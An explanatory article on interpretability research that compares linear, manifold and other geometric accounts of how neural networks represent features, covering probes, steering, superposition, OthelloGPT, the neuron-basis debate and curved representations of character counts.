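# How to Decide Between Rival Geometric Theories of Neural Network Representations

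## What a representation is and how claims about one are tested

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Engineers decide how the network learns, but training determines how it computes those numbers, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the lists mean. In much of this work, called interpretability, researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for where in that space the network stores a given piece of information, such as that a text is in French, that a statement is false, or that the day is Tuesday. They have proposed several shapes for how this information is arranged, and these are not obviously compatible.

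### Activations, directions and the residual stream

The list of numbers that a network holds at one layer, for one position in the input, is an activation. Each entry in the list is, loosely speaking, one neuron. In a working language model an activation has several thousand entries, but two are enough to show the ideas, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, supply a network of that size. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 for false or 1 for true, and should answer True only when both are 1. Its neurons hold

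h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂

h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

and the answer is True whenever h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 comes out above zero.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Plotted as points, the four activations are the corners of a square tilted by 20 degrees. Neither neuron represents a single input. For example, h₁ goes up with x₁ and down with x₂. But switching x₁ from 0 to 1 adds the same vector, (0.94, 0.34), to the activation whatever the value of x₂. That vector is the direction for x₁. The direction for x₂ is (−0.34, 0.94), at right angles to it, and each activation is the sum of the vectors for the inputs that are on.

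The multiples of a nonzero vector form a line through the origin, a one-dimensional subspace. A plane through the origin is a two-dimensional subspace, and the same idea extends to higher dimensions. An affine map multiplies a vector's entries by fixed weights, adds the results and then adds a constant, as in h₁ + h₂ − 1.8. Larger networks put nonlinear functions between affine maps, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without these functions, a stack of affine maps would be equivalent to a single affine map.

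Most language models are transformers, in which the layers share a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream after layer L is

starting vector + (attention output + feed-forward output) for layer 1 + … + the same for layer L.

The starting vector encodes the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. Each block takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it. No step in the stream singles out the individual neuron axes, so we have little reason to expect them to align with meaning. The axes can matter inside the feed-forward blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

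A feature, finally, is whatever researchers claim the network represents: a property of the input, or a variable in the computation.

### Reading an activation

The standard tool for reading a representation is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a feature from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to label a set of inputs, record the activations they produce, train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, and measure how well it does. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations. In the two-neuron network, for example, the probe 0.94·h₁ + 0.34·h₂ returns x₁, up to rounding, for all four inputs.

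More powerful probes can find more, but they can also memorise their training labels, so their accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang's remedy, as Belinkov describes it, is to subtract the accuracy that the same probe reaches on randomly assigned labels. Linear probes tend to keep most of their lead after the subtraction, while nonlinear probes tend to lose theirs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that a probe of unrestricted power measures only how much information about the feature the activation contains, in any form. This is a weak finding because the information may be hard to extract. For example, the signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but no linear readout can extract it until the brain has processed them further.

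Two other tools need no labels. The first, principal component analysis, finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points spreads most, and researchers often plot only the top two or three. The directions with the most spread may not be the meaningful ones. The tilted square spreads equally in every direction, so the method can't distinguish the arrows for x₁ and x₂ from any other perpendicular pair.

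A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the space has dimensions, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most coefficients to zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a given direction and try to name it. The autoencoder can only output sums of directions.

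### Changing an activation

Steering means changing an activation while a model runs to change what the model does, most often by adding a vector. A common choice is the mean difference, which is the average activation over texts that have some property minus the average over texts that lack it. For x₁ in the small network, the mean difference is (0.94, 0.34), the same vector as before. Adding it to the activation for (0, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network's answer changes to True.

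Steering shows that changing an activation has an effect, but the effect can arise in ways that are unusual for the model. Forcing h₁ to 1.34 on the input (0, 1) also flips the answer, even though no input gives that neuron a value above 0.94. In a large model, a steering vector may disturb several features at once or act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

An interchange intervention is a stricter test because it checks the network's output against a specific prediction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at a particular location. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the contents of that location with what the input (4, 5, 6) put there. If the hypothesis is right,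 the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

A swap test can fail even when the network uses the variable, if it swaps the wrong part of the activations. The two-neuron network uses x₁, but x₁ lies along a direction tilted away from the h₁ axis. If h₁ stored x₁, running the network on (0, 1) with the h₁ from (1, 1) would change the answer to True. The sum is instead 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays False.

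Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues built around this example, looks for the right tilt. It rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back:

new activation = R⁻¹ [ the part of R·base outside the chosen subspace + the part of R·source inside it ]

Here base and source are the activations from the two inputs, and R is the rotation. Researchers choose the size of the subspace in advance, keep the network's weights fixed, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the swaps give the predicted outputs as often as possible. In the small network, rotating the activations back by 20 degrees makes every swap give the predicted output. In a harder task, the network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. The hypothesis was that it computed "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" as intermediate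 steps. Swapping blocks of neurons reached at most 60 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent, while swapping after a learned rotation reached 100 percent.

Even a perfect score can mislead about what the subspace holds. In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the same method found a subspace that behaved exactly like the relation "this word implies that word", as dog implies mammal. The researchers then split the subspace into parts and found, with 97 to 98 percent accuracy, that the parts represented the identities of the two words. The network had stored the information needed to work out the relation there.

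### Formation and use

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that the literature often conflates. Formation is the claim that a feature can be read from the activation, and it concerns the path from input to activation. For formation to be linear, the survey requires that some weighted sum of the activation's components, plus a constant, predict the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. Use is the claim that the rest of the network relies on the feature to produce its output, and it concerns the path from activation to output. Its test requires an intervention on the representation that changes the output in the way the feature predicts.

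Either claim holds only for a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and a small change in how the feature is defined can greatly change the result. Linear probes on a model trained on Othello game records scored 62 to 75 percent at telling black stones from white. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player to move, accuracy reached 99 percent.

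A successful probe shows only that the network has formed the information, not that later layers use it. Researchers train the probe on activations and labels after the network itself is trained, so deleting every later layer would not change the probe's score. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network of three units that takes three numbers i, j and k. One unit holds i + j, and a probe reads the sum from it perfectly, but the output weight on that unit is zero, so the unit has no effect on the network's output.

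That network is contrived, but trained networks also carry information they don't use. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

Recent work on language models finds a similar gap between what a probe weights and what a model relies on. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B and used a sparse autoencoder to break its direction into parts. Removing parts that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27 percent of the model's True/False answers, compared with 6 percent for parts that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random parts. On statements that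 weren't used to choose the parts, the gap between shared and probe-only parts narrowed to 12 percent against 8.5. Some gap was bound to appear, because the researchers picked the shared parts for their influence on the output. The more telling result is that only about 12 percent of the parts most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the output was most sensitive.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked whether one direction can serve for both reading a concept and steering it. They tested a continuous range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, holding side effects on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for reading the concept was not the best for steering it. This is to be expected because a good probe gives less weight to directions in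 which texts vary for unrelated reasons, which tilts it away from the mean difference, and steering worked better closer to the mean difference.

Tests of use can also mislead. If researchers erase a feature and behaviour stays the same, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution. A successful swap is evidence for the proposed algorithm only if the alignment map, the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, is reasonably simple, because a flexible enough map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

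Some of the disagreement is about the word "representation". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find three standards across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. The first requires only that a state carry information, the second that it carry the information in a form some later stage could use, and the third that it actually affect behaviour. Linear decoding provides evidence about the second standard but cannot establish that the information is used. Harding's criterion, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires the system to use the information in performing the task. Two researchers can therefore accept the same data and still disagree about whether a network represents something.

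### Several shapes for the same points

There are four rival accounts of the geometry. In the linear account, features are directions and an activation is a sum of them. In the manifold account, some features are curves or surfaces whose points stand for different values of one concept. For example, the days of the week can lie around a circle. The onion account describes codes in which items share the same directions and are distinguished by their order of magnitude. In the polytope account, the basic unit is a region with flat walls, inside which the network acts as a single affine map.

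The four activations of the two-neuron network fit several geometric descriptions, so the points alone do little to decide between them. The activations are sums of two directions, and they also lie on a circle of radius 0.71. Their distances from the origin are 0, 1, 1 and 1.41, so length alone is enough to identify the True case. The line h₁ + h₂ = 1.8 also separates the True case from the other three.

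Changing an activation can rule out one of these explanations. If we turn the activation for (1, 1) to lie along the first neuron's axis while keeping its length of 1.41, it moves to (1.41, 0). Its entries now sum to 1.41, which is below 1.8, so the network answers False. The network therefore doesn't use length, even though length is perfectly readable from the activations. The directions and the wall both remain possible because here they describe the same computation. The circle remains untested because no input lands between the corners. Choosing between shapes that fit the same activations is harder for researchers, who work with thousands of dimensions and have no formula to consult.

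The answer matters to anyone who reads or steers a model. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can rely on formation alone, and Barez and colleagues defend probes on that ground. But a linear probe on a curved feature measures only the curve's projection onto one line, so values far apart on the curve can give the same reading. Steering depends on use and on the path taken, because a straight push from one point on a curve to another passes through activations that no input produces, where the network's behaviour is unknown.

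## The linear account: features as directions

The linear account grew out of work on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier language systems assigned to each word. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", so a single vector seemed to stand for the difference between male and female. But such regularities don't always hold. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 percent in a larger one. Researchers nonetheless applied the idea to the activations of much larger models. By Lee and colleagues' count, five papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 had by December 2025, though not always with the same meaning.

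### Features that add and scale

The phrase took off after Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that each feature has its own direction and that an activation is a weighted sum of those directions:

activation = x₁·W₁ + x₂·W₂ + x₃·W₃ + …

Here W₁ is the direction for the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. A language model presumably needs far more features than it has dimensions, but a space can have only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions. The proposed solution is superposition. Any given text involves only a few features, so the network can use nearly perpendicular directions, with some interference when overlapping features appear together. This would also explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated things, because if features outnumber neurons, some neurons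 must respond to more than one feature.

Elhage and colleagues also gave a reason for networks to favour this code. A neuron in the next layer applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the activation's components, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature has its own direction. A feature stored in a more complicated way would take more steps.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, revised the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that it had conflated the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thinks the mathematical property is the one that matters. It requires features to add, so that the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors, and to scale, so that a more intense version of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction.

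Under this definition a feature can fill a plane or a larger subspace. The days of the week could lie on a circle, with each day a ray from the centre and the distance along the ray showing how strongly the text evokes that day. A probe for Tuesday would still find a direction. But the definition excludes any code in which lengthening a vector changes what it represents, because length already stands for intensity. Olah expects most interpretability work to adapt easily to multidimensional features, but thinks researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if features didn't add and scale. A circle of weekdays therefore refutes the claim that all features are single directions, but not Olah's version.

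### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tackled a different ambiguity, which is what counts as evidence that a concept is linear. They found researchers using three notions:

- **Subspace:** the differences "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and so on all lie along one line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
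- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then proved that the three are connected at a model's last layer. The argument starts from how a language model chooses its next word. It compares its final activation, λ, with a stored vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary:

P(y) is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y))

The dot product λ · γ(y) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For a choice between two words, everything else cancels:

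log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose the subspace notion holds, so that this difference and the difference for every similar pair are positive multiples of one vector, γ_gender. The log odds of the female word are then a weighted sum of the entries of λ, with the same weights for every pair up to an overall scale. This weighted sum is a linear probe, and in one respect it is better than a probe trained on labelled text. If the French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a trained probe could use French as a sign of maleness, but γ_gender would not.

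Steering requires a vector that has a positive dot product with γ_gender and a dot product of zero with the vector for any independent concept, such as English versus French. Adding that vector to λ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king".

The vector that measures a concept and the vector that steers it are generally different. Whether they look alike depends on the inner product (the rule for measuring lengths and angles), and training does not settle which inner product is right. For example, if two concepts have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their dot products with a context vector λ = (2, 3) are 2 and 3. Changing the concept vectors to (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the context vector to (2, 1) leaves both dot products the same, so the model makes the same predictions, but the angle between the concept vectors falls from 90 to 45 degrees.

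Park and colleagues therefore choose the rule by meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other, as language and gender can, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A causal inner product is one that makes every such pair perpendicular. Under it, the measuring vector and the steering vector for a concept coincide. To estimate it, the researchers assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, which leads to

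⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ · Cov(γ)⁻¹ · v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the model's word vectors. The assumption doesn't pin down a unique rule. It leaves as many free parameters as there are dimensions, and this formula is the simplest choice.

In Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, the researchers found linear directions for gender, translation, plurals and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Lee and colleagues note, Golechha and Nandi later observed that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

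### Where the proofs stop

The final comparison with word vectors is one reason to expect linear structure. Jiang and colleagues went further, arguing that training a model to predict the next word pushes its activations towards such structure. But both analyses describe the model entirely by the formula for P(y), so they apply only to the activation just before the output. Lee and colleagues object to the common practice of citing these analyses as evidence about other layers.

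The objection has some force because the theory applies to the last layer, while the clearest linear results come from earlier layers. Probes and steering vectors for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. Probes for dates and places stop improving about halfway through. In a study of six traits that included hallucination and refusal, the best layer was the 15th of 28. Reports of non-linear features come most often from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

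*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives an argument for linear features that applies to the middle layers of a network. Once an attention block has computed its attention weights, it copies information between positions with a linear map. If a linear map is to extract a feature from many different contexts, the feature must occupy the same subspace in all of them. The proof is sound but makes a strong assumption, since it covers only features that a linear map can already decode.

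Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic, and replaced its linear output step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 percent. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. So a linear output step requires a linear code, but when the output step is nonlinear, the code can be linear but doesn't have to be. The feed-forward blocks in an ordinary transformer are also small nonlinear networks, so features read only by those blocks don't have to be linear either.

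Architecture alone can't explain why models represent some relations linearly. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B represent the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. Earlier work had found that models learn both relations well. Both pass through the same layers, so something else must explain the difference. Merullo and colleagues point to how often the paired names occur together in the training data.

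### How many features fit

If features are directions, a model with a few thousand dimensions has to store a great many of them without letting them drown each other out. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how many dimensions this takes. They suppose that there are m features in total, that at most k are active at once, and that a separate linear probe reads each one. If feature j has direction aⱼ and strength xⱼ, the probe bᵢ for feature i returns

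reading = xᵢ·(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of xⱼ·(bᵢ · aⱼ) over the other active features

The reading should equal xᵢ to within some error ε. Setting bᵢ · aᵢ to 1 makes the first term equal xᵢ, and the remaining terms are interference. If no strength exceeds 1, the interference stays below ε as long as every other bᵢ · aⱼ is below ε/k. Random directions can meet this condition, because the largest overlap between any two of m random unit vectors in d dimensions is roughly √(log m / d). About k²·log m / ε² dimensions are therefore enough.

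Garg and colleagues also prove that at least about (k² / log k)·log(m/k) dimensions are necessary, so no other arrangement does much better. The proof uses the table of all the dot products bᵢ · aⱼ, which has m rows and m columns but comes from vectors with only d entries. A theorem by Alon implies that if such a table has ones along its diagonal and d is small, some off-diagonal entry must be large. The same holds for every large subset of the features, so large entries must be common. Some probe therefore picks up interference from many features, and enough of it has the same sign to make its reading inaccurate. Giving the probes a constant and a nonlinear activation function barely helps.

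The number of dimensions needed grows slowly with the number of stored features, m, since squaring m only doubles log m, but doubling the number of active features, k, roughly quadruples it. These are worst-case guarantees, in which every combination of k features has to be readable, so a network that tolerates errors on rare combinations could need fewer dimensions. A shortage of dimensions is therefore a poor objection to the linear account, provided that only a few features are active at once.

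The result also exposes a gap in Elhage and colleagues' argument that the next layer can pick out a feature in one step. That argument requires features to be linearly readable as well as linearly stored. Classical results in signal processing show that about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store features as directions if any decoding method is allowed. But between that figure and the k² figure, activations can be exact sums of feature directions even when no set of linear probes can read the features.

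The stored directions also don't have to be close to perpendicular. Suppose "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" without error, and (0, 1) reads "happy" without error, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Even in a perfectly linear model, then, the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that stores it, so the gap that Sadeghi and Becker found between reading and steering is not evidence against linearity.

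### The Othello case

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that researchers trained on lists of moves from Othello games. It never receives a picture of the board, so if its activations contain the positions of the discs, it must have computed them from the moves.

Linear probes did poorly on this model when the labels were black and white. Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of probe, changed only the labels to "mine" and "yours", and reached 99 percent accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. Without their result, the earlier one would look like evidence that the network stores the board non-linearly.

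The two sets of labels are related as follows.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

Suppose the activation has one direction for the owner and another for whose turn it is. The four rows then sit at the corners of a square, with the black discs at two opposite corners and the white discs at the other two. A linear probe can recover ownership from these activations but not colour, because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. A nonlinear probe could recover colour by combining the two directions.

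It also makes more sense for the network to store ownership than colour. The rules of Othello are the same for both players with the colours swapped, so a network that represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" can use one set of rules on every turn.

### Making the claim testable

Supporters can fairly count the Othello result as a success. The linear account implied that a better description of the feature existed, and Nanda and colleagues found one that was simple and made sense for the task. But the account survived a failed test because the researchers redefined the feature, and if that's always allowed, no result can count against it.

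How serious this is depends on which claim is being made. Following Smith (2024), Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear, from a weak form, in which some are. One solid counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and Lee and colleagues think researchers have since found such counterexamples in circular and layered codes. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on the weak form, and that many use it only to justify linear tools.

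A more ambitious view, the strong feature hypothesis, adds to the strong form the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person could understand. A long enough catalogue of features would then completely describe the model. The hypothesis could be false even if the network represented every variable linearly. A network might keep an internal counter that makes sense only to someone who knows the procedure it belongs to. Its parts might also jointly implement the rule for how a knight moves in chess, without any feature that represents the rule.

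As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose making every claim local by fixing the model, layer, feature, dataset and tolerated error in advance and stating whether the claim concerns formation or use. With a tolerance of 5 percent, "disc colour is linear in the fourth layer of OthelloGPT, on these games" is false. The same claim about disc ownership is true, which neither contradicts the first result nor changes it.

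Even ordinary features need to be defined this carefully. One study of gender tests whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another measures gender bias in sentences about nurses. A result from one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

This makes each claim testable but gives up the generality that made the linear account interesting. Thousands of results, each for one feature in one model, would not make a theory of how networks represent things. A general theory would need a rule that predicts which features will be linear. Merullo and colleagues' finding about word frequency is a start, though so far it is a correlation for one kind of feature.

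### Single neurons as the directions

In a stricter version of the linear account, the directions are the output vectors of individual neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so the network comes with a list of directions. Work by Elhage and colleagues persuaded much of the field that individual neurons were too polysemantic for this list to be useful. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was a mistake.

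Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the first examples of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

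For language models, Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to gradual growth. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

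Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with a more systematic study of a newer Qwen model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. They name three outcomes that would have counted against the neuron view, and tested for each:

- **Neurons might rarely have an identifiable role of their own.** But switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent, and most neurons had one role that dominated their effect.
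- **A neuron's strongest activations might be too varied for a short description.** Where the researchers found several roles, there were only a few.
- **Descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires.** But a second model, given only the description, could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing it.

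The 95 percent figure is the least impressive of these results, because even a vague description would be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. The simulation result is a better test. A wrong description would put activations in the wrong places, and the damage would remain.

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. They read each neuron's contribution with the J-lens, which averages a model's sensitivity to small changes over many positions in text to give one linear map per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). They checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.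 A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated features if they are defined by what makes it fire, but only one if defined by what it adds. As in the Othello case, whether a neuron is clean depends on how the researcher defines its feature. The 1 percent figure concerns only concepts that a neuron adds together in one context, so a neuron could still add different things in different contexts.

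Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. The main measured challenge so far to treating neurons as the basis comes from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increased, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear job, a single prediction could involve too many neurons for anyone to follow.

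A residual stream with several thousand dimensions can't hold 286,000 perpendicular directions, so the neurons' outputs must overlap there even if each neuron has only one function. If Cammarata's claim is true, superposition isn't needed to explain messy neurons, but it is still present in the residual stream, where most probes and steering vectors operate.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models. The 90 percent estimate can at least be tested. It would be wrong if independent labellers, using a definition of "one job" they had fixed beforehand, found many neurons whose strong activations do unrelated things. inneratom-ai's next project is a labelling study of this kind.

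## The manifold account: features as curves and surfaces

A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close enough. A curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because any short stretch of it is nearly a straight line, and the surface of a globe is a two-dimensional one. A manifold can sit in a space that has more dimensions than it does. For example, one number is enough to give a position along the wire of a coiled spring, but the spring takes up three dimensions of space.

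According to the manifold account, a network stores some concepts as curves or surfaces. An activation's position on the shape gives the concept's value, such as the year a text is about, and points close together along the shape stand for similar values. If every feature were a single direction, the network would have to store the years of a century either along one direction, with later years further out, or as a hundred unrelated directions. On a curve, the years can share a few dimensions and stay in order.

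### When a feature is more than a sum of smaller ones

A curve in a plane has two coordinates, so one can always describe it as two ordinary features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when that description is justified. Their test rotates and shifts the points that a feature produces, then splits their coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation makes a and b statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are. It is also reducible if it is a mixture, meaning that in some cases b stays fixed while a varies, and those cases never overlap with the rest. Dog breeds would form a mixture if each breed had its own axis. A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible.

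Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

S = the smallest mutual information between a and b, over all rotations

where mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Confusingly, a low score means that the feature separates easily. For a feature in a plane, they try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information at each from a 40-by-40 grid. The mixture index is

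M = the largest share of points with |v·f + c| < ε × (root mean square of v·f + c)

Here f is the feature's vector, v and c define a line, and ε is a small number such as 0.1. M is the largest share of points that a single narrow band can contain. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

Points spread evenly around a circle do well on both scores. However the circle is rotated, a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical one to two values, and with ε at 0.1, no band contains more than about 22 percent of the points. Ten equally common dog breeds with an axis each do badly. The value on any one axis is zero for nine of the ten breeds, so M is at least 90 percent.

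Engels and colleagues applied the two scores to 1,000 clusters of sparse autoencoder directions in GPT-2 small. The clusters for days, months and years, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The rankings agreed well with their earlier picks, though combining the two scores differently dropped the months to 105th. They were unsure why they hadn't found more interpretable multidimensional features.

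A bigger weakness is that both indices describe the data, not how the network uses it. If most tall people in the training texts were also heavy, height and weight would be statistically dependent and could look like a single irreducible feature, even if later layers always used them separately. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical.

### Why a network would bend a feature

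*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory of where such curves come from. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as the number of years between two dates. Modell et al. assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions (the cosine of the angle between them) is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values.

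The consequence takes three lines. For two unit vectors u and v,

|u − v|² = 2 − 2·cos(u, v)

cos(u, v) ≈ 1 + g′(0)·d², where g′(0) is negative

so |u − v| ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

Adding up many short steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. Ten years take up as much of the curve in the 1920s as in the 1980s. This holds only along the curve. A straight line between two distant points can cut across a bend, so its length may be a poor measure of how far apart the two values are.

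This explains what distance means on the curve but not why the curve bends through several dimensions. Modell and colleagues argue that it bends because later layers read activations largely through linear maps. If a network stores a quantity z as a position on a straight line, a linear readout a·z + b can only rise or fall steadily, so it can't respond most strongly to the middle of the century. If the activation also contains z², then z − z² is a linear readout that peaks halfway between 0 and 1. Each further power of z lets linear readouts express more functions and gives the curve another dimension to bend through.

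For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, Modell and colleagues measured position along the curve by stepping between neighbouring points, and the resulting order matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. This confirms that the points are in order, but points on a straight line would have scored just as well. The evidence that the curve bends comes from the plots. Modell and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the curve.

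### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-understood curve that a model uses. The paper studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute the length of the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and reinserted them at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

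A linear probe predicts the character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, which means its predictions account for 98.5 percent of the variation in the count. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve rather than a line. The curve twists through six dimensions, which together contain 95 percent of the variance, and it looks like a helix in the first three. A linear probe can still predict the count because the curve advances steadily in one direction while it twists in the others.

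Two interventions showed that the model uses these dimensions. Deleting them at an early layer did much harm only where the next token was a line break. For a finer test, the researchers took a passage whose last line was 42 characters long and changed the perceived count:

new activation = old activation − average for count 42 + average for count c

Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

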